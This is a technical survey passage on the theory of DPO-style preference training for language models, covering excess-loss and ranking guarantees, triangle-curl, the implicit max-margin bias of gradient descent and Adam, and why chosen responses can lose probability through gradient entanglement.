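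This sum is the curl of the triangle. Triangle-curl, written I, is the average squared curl over random triples of responses to the same prompt, and it is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Wills and colleagues prove that a large enough network can bring the excess loss down to about I/24 or lower. They also prove that if all true and predicted probabilities stay between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²I/6, however large the network. If A, B and C are the only responses and are equally common, I is 0.22 in the example and I/24 is 0.009. In a cycle where 73% prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the curl is 3, I is 2 and I/24 is 0.083.

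The order can still be correct when some excess is unavoidable. In the first example, the best-fitting scores still put A first and C last. In the cycle, every ranking gets at least one pair wrong. Even when one ranking would satisfy the majority on every pair, DPO can produce a different ranking. According to *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), if every judge ranks all the responses and the reference model gives them equal probability, DPO's optimum orders them by Borda count, which gives a response one point each time a judge places it above another.

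Suppose three judges rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. If a response gets one point each time a judge ranks it above another, B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2, so DPO puts B first even though three of the five judges prefer A to B. The best-fitting scores predict that 58% of judges prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

The results on triangle-curl assume that both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution. Pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's, as in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, breaks this assumption, but the calibration inequality holds without it. Wills and colleagues leave methods for estimating triangle-curl from data to future work, so they don't report how large it is in real preference datasets.

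### Excess loss against the best model in a class

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) compare a model with the best function in a restricted class, such as networks of a given size, instead of the best function of any kind. They assume that the class can order any single pair of responses either way and that it contains the function that scores every response zero. Under DPO, that function is the reference model, since every reward margin starts at zero. They also assume that for any ε > 0, there are two different responses whose scores differ by at most ε under every function in the class. Near-synonyms are the obvious candidates.

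The proof uses a distribution with only one such pair, on which judges always prefer the same response. If ε is 0.01, the best function in the class orders the pair correctly, but with a margin of at most 0.01, so its loss is at least 0.688. The zero function has a loss of 0.693, so its excess over the best function is at most 0.005. But it fails to order the pair, which the paper counts as an error, so its ranking error is 1, while the best function's is 0. With ε = 0.0001, the excess falls to 0.00005 and the error is still 1. Any guarantee that varies continuously with the excess must therefore allow an error of 1 even at an excess of zero, so it can't rule out any ranking error.

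The argument doesn't depend on how ties are counted, because the class also contains a function that reverses the pair by at most 0.01, with an excess of at most 0.01.

This example doesn't contradict the calibration inequality, because the inequality measures excess loss relative to the lowest loss over all functions, including those outside the class. Some function outside the class gives the pair an enormous margin, so L\* is zero and the zero function's excess is 0.693. The inequality then allows a shortfall of 1.18, more than the largest possible one. Neither result guarantees anything about this pair. But an excess of 0.02 over the best of all functions is much stronger than an excess of 0.02 over the best available network, and good optimization can achieve only the second.

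*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which even perfect optimization within a model class fails. The model has three responses and one adjustable parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. DPO moved the probabilities to 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, which put the responses in the wrong order and lowered the average true reward below that of the starting model. IPO failed in the same way. When the data contained ten comparisons of each pair, both methods raised the reward, so the failure depended on how often each pair appeared. It comes from a limitation of the model rather than from triangle-curl in the preferences.

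Mohri and Zhong regard their assumptions as typical of neural networks, but this is only plausible if the scores have a limited range. If a network can order a pair correctly by a tiny margin, multiplying its scores by a large constant makes that margin arbitrarily large. A class that allows such scaling therefore can't contain pairs that it can separate only by a small margin. They also rely on scaling for an exception, in which a scalable model that can correctly order a finite set of pairs with unanimous labels will do so as its loss goes to zero. One misordered pair adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so an average loss below 0.693/n on n pairs means that every pair is ordered correctly. For 100,000 pairs, the average loss would have to be below 0.000007.

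### A target margin that depends on meaning

One way to restore the guarantee is to require every function in the class to separate the rewards of every pair by at least γ. Mohri and Zhong prove that the excess ranking error is then at most the excess loss divided by γ, apart from correction terms for the limits of the class. With γ = 1, an excess loss of 0.02 raises the share of misordered pairs by at most 2 percentage points over the best function's. However, a network whose scores vary continuously can't meet this requirement if it prefers one response for some prompts and the other for different prompts, because its margin must pass through zero somewhere in between.

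They therefore move γ into the loss as a target margin, −log σ(u − γ), as SimPO does. The share of misordered pairs is then at most the average shifted loss divided by ln(1 + e^γ). With γ = 0, the divisor is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the same crude limit as before.

A higher target increases both the divisor and the loss on correctly ordered pairs. For a model with a reward margin of 3 on every pair, the limit is 7.0% without a target, 9.7% with a target of 1 and 22.7% with a target of 3. On the pair that the class can barely separate, the zero function's shifted loss is ln(1 + e^γ), so the limit is 1 for every γ. The target therefore doesn't restore the guarantee in this case, although Mohri and Zhong call it necessary for consistency. If a target helps, it does so by changing what the model learns.

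A uniform target also requires the same gap between two paraphrases as between a right answer and a wrong one. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) makes the target proportional to the difference in meaning:

L_SA-DPO = −log σ(u − τΔ(y⁺, y⁻))

In the main experiments, Δ is one minus the cosine similarity between the two responses' embeddings, which come from a separate model, and τ sets the scale. If two responses have the same embedding, their target is zero and the loss is the same as in plain DPO.

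Mohri and Zhong tested the method with Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and with Qwen2.5-7B on Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k, another preference dataset. They split the test pairs at the median semantic distance. The table shows average ranking accuracy over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
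| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct responses | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar responses | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO gains about two points over DPO, except on the most ambiguous pairs, where it gains eleven. It is hard to say how much of this comes from scaling the target. In the Qwen experiments, the researchers chose τ so that the average target matched SimPO's 0.7, but SimPO also drops the reference model and averages over tokens. DPO with a uniform target of 0.7 would have been a cleaner comparison. A ranking model ranked SA-DPO's generated responses above DPO's on 58.5% of 200 prompts, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 65%.

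A smaller experiment casts doubt on the explanation. On 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 and a margin of 1.70, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 and a margin of 6.32. The paper attributes DPO's result to a margin requirement that SA-DPO relaxes. But plain DPO has no target margin to relax, and adding a positive one can only raise the loss at any given margin. SA-DPO reached its lower loss by separating the responses more widely than DPO did, although it is meant to separate such pairs less.

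The researchers also compared three losses, each penalizing misordered pairs more steeply than the last, using a target of 1 on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (HH-RLHF). Accuracy was 71.6% with the logistic loss, 94.5% with a squared loss and 99.7% with a cubic one. Human labels in such data are noisy, so the 99.7% probably reflects a close fit to the training pairs more than better ranking of new ones.

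### Reward order and probability order

All these guarantees concern the sign of the reward margin, which can be positive even when the model gives the rejected response a higher probability. But the model generates text from its own probabilities, so the sign of m is what matters for its output. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines "ranking accuracy" as the share of pairs on which the chosen response is at least as probable as the rejected one.

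Even ideal training can leave this order wrong. If the data contain the true split η and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, Chen and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF share the optimum

m = m₀ + (1/β) · ln(η / (1 − η))

With β = 0.1 and 80% of judges in favour of the chosen response, the log-probability margin rises by 13.9, which improves the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of about a million. However, the log-probabilities of two whole responses can easily differ by more than 13.9. If the reference model assigns the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen response's, the optimal model still assigns it one 6.1 higher.

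In practice, training often stops far from this optimum. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.31 for c = 10 and 0.0067 for c = 50. The factor that scales the DPO gradient shrinks as the loss falls, and for c = 50 it is only 0.0067 when the two responses become equally probable. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this effect premature satisfaction.

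Chen and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models, but their results show how large the gap was. Most of the preference-trained models they tested had ranking accuracies below 60% on common datasets. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, four 7-billion-parameter chat models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, scored between 40% and 42%. These raw scores are low partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, and averaging log-probabilities over tokens raised them to between 53% and 54%. With perfect optimization, the same models would have scored between 93% and 99% on the raw measure, taking the median over a range of β values.

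They also trained three models with DPO on HH-RLHF. In the run they describe in most detail, with Pythia 2.8B, the reward margins rose steadily. But when the validation loss reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had misordered. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already in the right order.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum would leave the rejected response at least as probable as the chosen one on 45.5% of pairs. This figure depends on the scale of the rewards. On average, the optimum raises the log-probability margin by only 0.20, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges with such rewards would prefer the chosen response just 50.5% of the time. The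 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs that the reference model already misorders. If 80% of judges preferred the chosen response in each pair, the margin would rise by 13.9. Given the reported spread of m₀, and assuming a roughly normal distribution, about a third of pairs would still be misordered.

Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the RLHF optimum prefers the chosen response on every pair. They argue that DPO otherwise pushes m towards infinity, while the RLHF optimum is finite and may be negative. But with one-sided labels, DPO pushes m towards infinity on every pair, including those that meet their condition. With labels in the true proportions, the two methods share an optimum on every pair. The condition therefore identifies the pairs on which this shared optimum makes the chosen response more probable than the rejected one,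 not the pairs on which DPO and RLHF agree.

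## Which solution gradient descent picks when margins can keep growing

With one-sided labels, the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as its margin grows, so training has no finite endpoint, though it still has a direction. Many parameter settings may order all the training pairs correctly but rank new pairs differently, so it matters which one training approaches. Theorists use the term "implicit bias" for an algorithm's tendency to reach one particular solution among many that fit the data equally well.

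### Why the loss has no finite minimum

Training pairs are separable if some setting of the parameters orders them all correctly. For an explicit reward model with a fixed hidden representation, this means some weight vector w gives every feature difference ψ a positive margin w · ψ. Scaling this w up lowers the logistic loss on every pair, and the total loss approaches zero without reaching it at any finite w. From any starting point, a step along a separating direction also lowers the loss on every pair, so the gradient is never zero and training can't settle at any finite w.

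Separability is easy to achieve in a large model. If the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs, then for any labels and any choice of margins, some w gives every pair its chosen margin.

When the labels contain a contradiction that the model can't fit, the loss is lowest at a finite margin. Suppose ten judges compare the same two responses and split 8 to 2. If u is the reward margin, the average loss is 0.8 ln(1 + e⁻ᵘ) + 0.2 ln(1 + eᵘ). Its minimum is 0.50, at u = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The loss rises to 0.65 at u = 3, because the wider margin adds more loss on the two dissenting verdicts than it removes on the other eight.

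Disagreement among judges has this effect only if it appears in the dataset. If 80% of judges prefer one response, the verdicts will still be unanimous for 68% of pairs judged twice and 33% of pairs judged five times.

### How the reference model loses its pull

One-sided verdicts make DPO's optimum ignore β, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out, and the formula for the optimal model shows how. Under that formula, the odds of the rejected response against the chosen one are

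π\*(y⁻) / π\*(y⁺) = [π_ref(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁺)] · exp(−(r⁺ − r⁻) / β)

When the reward difference is 2, β has a large effect on the exponential factor, which is 0.82 for β = 10, 0.14 for β = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for β = 0.1. But unanimous verdicts require an infinite reward difference, which makes the factor zero for every β.

They illustrate this with three possible responses and one preference for each pair: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. After 18,000 steps with the Adam optimizer, DPO had moved essentially all the probability to A for every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when its regularization was strong. If C had beaten A instead, the preferences would have formed a cycle. The reward margins around a cycle sum to zero, so DPO's lowest average loss is ln 2, which the model reaches by staying at the reference.

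The opposite failure is probably more common in real data. A response that has lost a comparison and never won one also ends up with zero probability under DPO, for any β. In a dataset where most responses appear only once, nearly every rejected response meets this condition.

RLHF starts from the same one-sided preferences, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that its separate reward model protects it. Developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits and outputs finite rewards. Because the rewards are finite, the penalty for moving away from the reference model still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

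They mention early stopping as another safeguard, and β matters in a run that stops early. In Im and Li's equation for the reward margins, β only scales the speed, by a factor of β². Halving β makes the margins follow the same path four times as slowly under gradient descent, so a run stopped at the same step gets less far along it.

### The maximum-margin direction

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where a linear model is heading. For separable data, a logistic or similar loss, any starting point and a small enough fixed step size, they prove that after t steps of gradient descent

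w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. Its direction therefore has the largest normalized margin, which is the smallest margin divided by the vector's length and equals 1/‖ŵ‖ for ŵ. For almost every dataset, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded while log t grows, so the direction of w approaches that of ŵ, even though the loss has no explicit term favoring it.

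The direction converges very slowly. Its error shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million lowers the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but only halves the error in the direction.

The hardest pairs determine the limit because the loss gives each pair a weight of σ(−u) in the gradient step, which is close to e⁻ᵘ once u is large. Suppose three pairs have feature differences (2, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3). The shortest vector with margins of at least 1 is ŵ = (0.5, 1), which gives margins of 1, 1 and 4.5. When w has grown to ŵ log t, the first two pairs have weights near 1/t and the third has a weight near t⁻⁴·⁵. After 1,000 steps, the third pair's weight is smaller by a factor of about 30 billion. From then on, each step is practically a combination of the feature differences of the first two pairs, called the support pairs, and w takes on the direction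 of that combination. Deleting the third pair, or moving it to (300, 300), would leave the limit unchanged.

Soudry and colleagues draw a practical warning from the theorem. If ŵ misorders even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises without limit, because the growing weights make that error more and more costly. Meanwhile the share of errors can keep falling. They saw this in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs:

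| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 400 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

They recommend deciding when to stop by the validation error. For preference training, the equivalent is the accuracy on held-out pairs.

### Other losses

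The maximum-margin result depends on how quickly the loss flattens. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) extend it to losses whose tails fall faster than any power of u, and show that it fails for polynomial tails. If the loss falls like 1/u, a pair's weight is about 1/u², so a pair with twice the margin of another always has a quarter of its weight, however long w becomes, and easy pairs keep contributing to the gradient. Among the tails they analyse, the exponential one gives the fastest convergence with a fixed step size. Steps that grow as the gradient shrinks improve the rate for the exponential loss from 1/log t to log t/√t.

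A target margin inside a logistic loss, as in SimPO, doesn't change the limit. For large u, −log σ(u − γ) is about e^γ · e⁻ᵘ, so the target multiplies the tail by a constant, which affects only the bounded remainder ρ(t). Fixed targets that differ from pair to pair don't change the limit either.

Nacson and colleagues report that training with a hinge loss, such as SLiC's threshold term, typically stops at a finite solution that depends on the starting point. Once every pair has passed the threshold, the hinge loss has zero gradient, so it no longer turns w towards the maximum-margin direction.

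Squared losses such as IPO also have finite solutions, and in general every pair affects them. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that when a model's log-probability ratios are linear in its parameters, IPO is ordinary linear regression with the same target for every pair. With a target of 1, regression on the three pairs above gives w = (0.29, 0.14), while the maximum-margin solution is (0.5, 1). They differ because the easy pair (3, 3) would overshoot its target if the other two pairs reached theirs. If a model has enough parameters to meet every target exactly, gradient descent on a squared loss ends at the solution nearest to its starting point, as Vardi (2022) explains for linear regression in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*.

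### Adam and deep networks

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so all parameters move at similar speeds. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove that when a linear model is trained on the whole dataset at each step, Adam maximizes the ℓ∞ margin, which divides the smallest margin by the largest absolute weight instead of by the length of w. For a single pair with feature difference (3, 1), gradient descent converges to the direction (3, 1) and Adam to the direction (1, 1).

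Adam also converges faster. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the gap to the best ℓ∞ margin shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/4), so taking sixteen times as many steps halves the bound. The proof omits the small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that implementations add to the denominator of Adam's update. With that constant, Adam would eventually behave like gradient descent, but Zhang and colleagues argue that training seldom runs long enough to reach that point.

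In practice, each training step uses a small batch of examples, which doesn't change the limit of gradient descent but can change Adam's. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam with one example per step. It constructs datasets on which per-sample Adam converges to the ordinary maximum-margin direction, while Adam on the full dataset converges to the ℓ∞ one. For other datasets, the limit depends on the data. The results differ because per-sample Adam's denominator accumulates the squared gradients of single examples, which can be large even where the gradients nearly cancel in the average. A developer who trains with batches of 64 or 128 pairs therefore can't tell from either theorem which margin the run favours.

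The conclusions are weaker for deep networks. Most results concern homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Vardi explains that once the loss is small enough, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem. Such a point satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, like a point with zero slope in calculus, but it may not even be a local maximum. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove similar results for Adam, again with the ℓ∞ margin, and for Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, with a different margin. They assume that the learning rate decays at a suitable pace and that the parameters converge in direction.

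*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to networks with residual connections, which language models have. The result applies only once the loss is very low. Even for a homogeneous network, the average exponential loss must first fall below 1/n, or 0.000017 for 60,000 examples, and the threshold is lower still for non-homogeneous networks. Language models also differ from these networks because doubling the weights in an attention layer sharpens its attention instead of scaling its output by a fixed power. The theorems also measure the parameters' distance from zero, whereas DPO's reward margins are zero at the reference model.

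### DPO as a maximum-margin problem

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid the second difficulty by measuring from the reference model. They replace the network with its linear approximation around the starting point. For a small change Δθ in the parameters, the reward margin of pair i is then

uᵢ ≈ Φᵢ · Δθ, with Φᵢ = β[∇log π(yᵢ⁺ | xᵢ) − ∇log π(yᵢ⁻ | xᵢ)]

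The gradients are taken at the starting model, so Φᵢ stays fixed during training. It has one entry for each parameter of the network and plays the same role as ψ in an explicit reward model. DPO becomes logistic regression on the vectors Φᵢ, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies. If the pairs are separable, the direction of Δθ approaches the one with the largest normalized margin.

After training for a time T with infinitely small steps, the change in the parameters is exactly

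Δθ(T) = Σᵢ Aᵢ(T) Φᵢ

where Aᵢ(T) is pair i's gradient weight σ(−uᵢ), accumulated from the start of training. An unseen pair with gradient difference Φ̃ therefore has a reward margin of Σᵢ Aᵢ (Φᵢ · Φ̃). Each training pair votes on the new pair in proportion to its cumulative weight and its similarity, and in the limit only the support pairs have a say.

To see whether real training runs concentrate in this way, Sasaki and Sato summed σ(−uᵢ) over the training steps for each of 1,000 pairs. They computed the share of the total that came from the top tenth of pairs, which would be 10% if all pairs counted equally. The GPT-2 models were trained on HH-RLHF, and the larger models were trained on UltraFeedback.

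| Model | Early | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% (epoch 1) | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% (epoch 1) | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% (epoch 1) | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% (epoch 1) | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |

The paper also uses the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, but only to measure how many entries of Φᵢ are close to zero, so it gives no concentration figure for that model.

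The weights clearly become unequal, but in GPT-2 the other 900 pairs still account for more than half of the total weight after 1,000 epochs. Unequal weights also don't prove that there are few support pairs. If the vectors Φᵢ were all perpendicular, every pair would be a support pair, and one whose Φᵢ is a third as long as another's would end up with nine times the weight.

The figures for the larger models are hard to reconcile with cumulative weights. A pair's weight starts at one half and can never exceed 1. If the weights averaged 0.4 in the first epoch, and in the second the top hundred pairs had the maximum weight of 1 while all others had zero, the cumulative share of the top tenth would be at most 29%, not 40% or more. The figures would make more sense if each covered a single epoch.

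Sasaki and Sato also derive an upper bound of λ/γ² on the number of support pairs, where γ is the largest achievable normalized margin and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all products Φᵢ · Φⱼ. For runs on 100 pairs, they report that the bound allows at most 14 support pairs in GPT-2 Small and 11 in GPT-2 Medium.

These low values can't be correct. The maximum-margin direction gives each of the n pairs a margin of at least γ, so the sum of all n vectors Φᵢ has a length of at least nγ. By the definition of λ, that length is at most √(nλ), so λ/γ² is at least n. For 100 pairs, the bound is therefore always at least 100 and can't rule out any support pairs. γ was estimated from the training run, which can only make the bound larger. The low values suggest a mismatch in the calculation, perhaps the use of margins from the trained network instead of linearized ones.

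The same runs can be used to check the predicted growth. In GPT-2 Medium, the average gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses was 11.7 at epoch 1, 54.0 at epoch 100 and 128.6 at epoch 1,000. If the gap grew in proportion to log t, it would increase half as much over the last 900 epochs as over the first 99. Instead, it increased about 1.8 times as much. An adaptive optimizer could cause this, as could a failure of the linear approximation, which Sasaki and Sato acknowledge may not hold throughout training.

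### Runs of one to three epochs

A typical DPO run ends long before it approaches any of these limits. With 60,000 pairs and batches of 128, one epoch is about 470 steps and three epochs are about 1,400. If the error in the direction shrinks as 1/log t, the two extra epochs reduce it by only 15%. Adam converges faster, but the theorems for Adam require learning rates that add up to infinity, and developers usually lower the learning rate to almost zero by the end of the run.

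The weights aren't yet in the exponential regime either. Two pairs with reward margins of 1 and 2 have gradient weights of 0.27 and 0.12, so the easier pair still counts nearly half as much as the harder one. At margins of 10 and 20, the ratio would be about 22,000 to 1. At the start, all weights are one half, and gradient descent moves the parameters along the plain average of the vectors Φᵢ. A short run ends between this average and the maximum-margin direction, probably nearer to the average if it lasts only one epoch. Every pair is also new to the model during the first epoch, so the steps follow the expected loss on new pairs, which has a finite minimum wherever judges disagree.

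Vardi gives two more reasons not to rely on the limit. In one family of simple networks, the starting point can still determine the solution when the loss is as low as 10⁻¹⁰. And a linear model can predict well before it reaches the limit. Vardi cites Ohad Shamir's proof that gradient descent achieves a large enough margin on enough of the data much earlier. The limit theorem best describes the drift that sets in when developers train for many epochs on the same pairs. Im and Li's finite-time analysis, in which every pair keeps at least half its initial weight, is the closer model for a run of one to three epochs.

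### When the hard pairs are mislabelled

The drift towards hard pairs is useful if the model can learn a fine distinction from them, but harmful if they are hard because someone labelled them wrongly. Suppose 1,000 correctly labelled pairs have the feature difference (2, 0), and one mislabelled pair has (−1, 3). The maximum-margin solution is (0.5, 0) without the mislabelled pair and (0.5, 0.5) with it, a turn of 45 degrees. This reverses the order of a new pair with feature difference (1, −2), whose margin changes from 0.5 to −0.5. Adding another million correct pairs at (2, 0) wouldn't change the direction that gradient descent approaches.

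Early in training, those correct pairs outweigh the error, because the average of all the feature differences points almost exactly along (2, 0). The damage comes from continuing to train until the model also fits the wrong label. Developers with noisy labels therefore have a reason to stop early besides saving compute.

Labelling errors can account for much of the gradient long before the limit. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong and the model has learned the correct preference everywhere, with a reward margin of 2 on the correctly labelled pairs and −2 on the mislabelled ones. The gradient weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the mislabelled tenth accounts for 45% of the total weight. That is within the range that Sasaki and Sato measured for the top tenth of pairs at the end of training. Their measurement can't distinguish informative pairs from labelling errors, and they don't report what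 the heavily weighted pairs contain.

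## How the margin can grow while both responses lose probability

On separable pairs, gradient descent keeps widening the margins, and the maximum-margin theorem gives the direction it approaches. But a margin is a difference between two log-probabilities, so the theorem does not determine whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely during training. That depends on which probabilities the loss allows and on how the model's parameters link the two responses.

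### One constraint for two probabilities

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *C-3DPO* that the loss is under-specified because each pair has two probabilities and the loss constrains only their ratio. In their example, a soft label makes 20 to 1 the ideal ratio, and the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. Training can reach that ratio by raising both probabilities, for instance to 0.4 and 0.02, or by lowering both. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, which limits how far they can rise, but they can keep falling towards zero.

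Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that when a prompt has many training responses, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor also leaves the DPO loss unchanged. With a factor of 0.001, the model would almost never produce any of those responses, and the freed probability could go to any responses outside the training data.

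With ordinary one-sided labels, the ratio has no finite target and the range of solutions is even wider. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, describe all the solutions for a simple case in which each response has its own parameter and no response appears in more than one pair. A model approaches the lowest possible loss if the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and that of every chosen response stays above zero by any amount. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that rates both responses equally, a chosen response at 10⁻⁶ and a rejected one at 10⁻²⁶ give a loss of only 0.01. Fisch and colleagues consider their assumptions fairly realistic, since most datasets have one or a few verdicts per pair and the models have billions of parameters. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) plots the loss against the two probabilities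 and also finds that it is lowest wherever the rejected response is near zero, at any value for the chosen one.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) points out that the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so if the chosen response's probability has fallen, later training does little to raise it. In the example with 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻²⁶, the pair's gradient weight has dropped to 0.01.

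The loss permits both responses to lose probability, but it also permits models that give the chosen responses nearly all the probability. Something else must explain why training so often makes the chosen responses less likely.

### With separate parameters, the chosen response rises

A growing margin doesn't by itself force the chosen response's probability down. To see this, suppose a model has a separate adjustable logit (score before the softmax) for every token in each context, and both responses are one token long, with probabilities π⁺ and π⁻.

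Raising a token's logit raises its own log-probability and lowers that of all the others. The gradient of log π⁺ therefore has the entry 1 − π⁺ for the chosen token and −πⱼ for every other token j. The gradient of log π⁻ has 1 − π⁻ for the rejected token and −πⱼ for every other. DPO follows the difference between these gradients, in which the probabilities cancel. What remains is 1 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected token and 0 for the rest. One step thus adds some amount C to the chosen logit and subtracts C from the rejected one, where C is the step size times βσ(−u) and u is the reward margin. For a small step, the log-probabilities change as follows:

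| Token | Change in log-probability | With π⁺ = 0.30 and π⁻ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | C(1 − π⁺ + π⁻) | +0.9C |
| Rejected | −C(1 + π⁺ − π⁻) | −1.1C |
| Any other | C(π⁻ − π⁺) | −0.1C |

The chosen token always gains, and the margin grows by 2C. Yuan and colleagues derive the same expression for the chosen token in their appendix, although their main text swaps the signs of the two probabilities. The result also holds for large steps, because a step multiplies the chosen token's unnormalized score by e^C and the normalizing constant by an average of e^C, e^−C and 1, which is smaller than e^C.

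Longer responses behave the same way in this imaginary model. Before the first difference, both responses have the same tokens in the same contexts, so their gradients cancel and the probabilities of those tokens don't change. The table applies at the first difference. After it, the two responses have different contexts and therefore different parameters, so DPO raises the probability of every remaining chosen token. Training on one pair therefore could never lower the probability of its chosen response from 0.30 to 0.03.

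Real models share parameters, which allows the chosen response to lose probability. Sharing only the last layer isn't enough, at least for one-token responses. If only that layer is trainable, both tokens follow the same fixed hidden embedding h, which only multiplies every change in the table by the squared length of h. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a model that spreads its probability evenly over some set of tokens. But when Razin and colleagues trained whole networks on a single prompt with one-token responses, the chosen token lost probability in every run. Training the whole network also changes h, which moves the logits of all tokens at once, by amounts that depend on the geometry of their embeddings. These runs had no long responses or interference between prompts, so neither is necessary for displacement.

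Fisch and colleagues study a miniature model with a different kind of sharing. It has one logit per token and uses it at every position, whatever the context. Take a vocabulary of a, b and c, the chosen response "a b" and the rejected response "c b". Training raises the logit of a by some amount t and lowers that of c by the same amount:

| t | Probability of "a b" | Log-probability margin |
|---|---|---|
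| 0 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 0.165 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 10 |

At first the chosen response becomes more probable. But the higher logit for a also applies at the second position, where it lowers the probability of b, the token that the chosen response has there. Fisch and colleagues prove that if all logits start out equal, an upper bound on the chosen response's probability in this model falls with every step. The bound starts at 1, so the probability can still rise at first.

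### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues work out the effect of sharing for any network. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to all the parameters. A DPO step changes the parameters by C(g⁺ − g⁻). For a small step, the change in a log-probability is its own gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters, so

Δ log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ C(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

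Δ log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ C(g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

Each response's change depends on the other's gradient, a dependence Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, C‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* that the same formulas hold exactly as rates of change when the steps are infinitely small.

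Three outcomes are possible, depending on the inner product g⁺ · g⁻:

| Inner product | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than either squared length | rises | falls |
| Between ‖g⁺‖² and a larger ‖g⁻‖² | falls | falls faster |
| Between ‖g⁻‖² and a larger ‖g⁺‖² | rises faster | rises |

The chosen response can't fall while the rejected one rises, because the margin would then shrink.

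Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients shows that the chosen response's probability falls only if their cosine similarity exceeds ‖g⁺‖/‖g⁻‖, so the rejected gradient must be longer. If both gradients have the same length, the chosen response's probability doesn't fall to first order, however similar they are.

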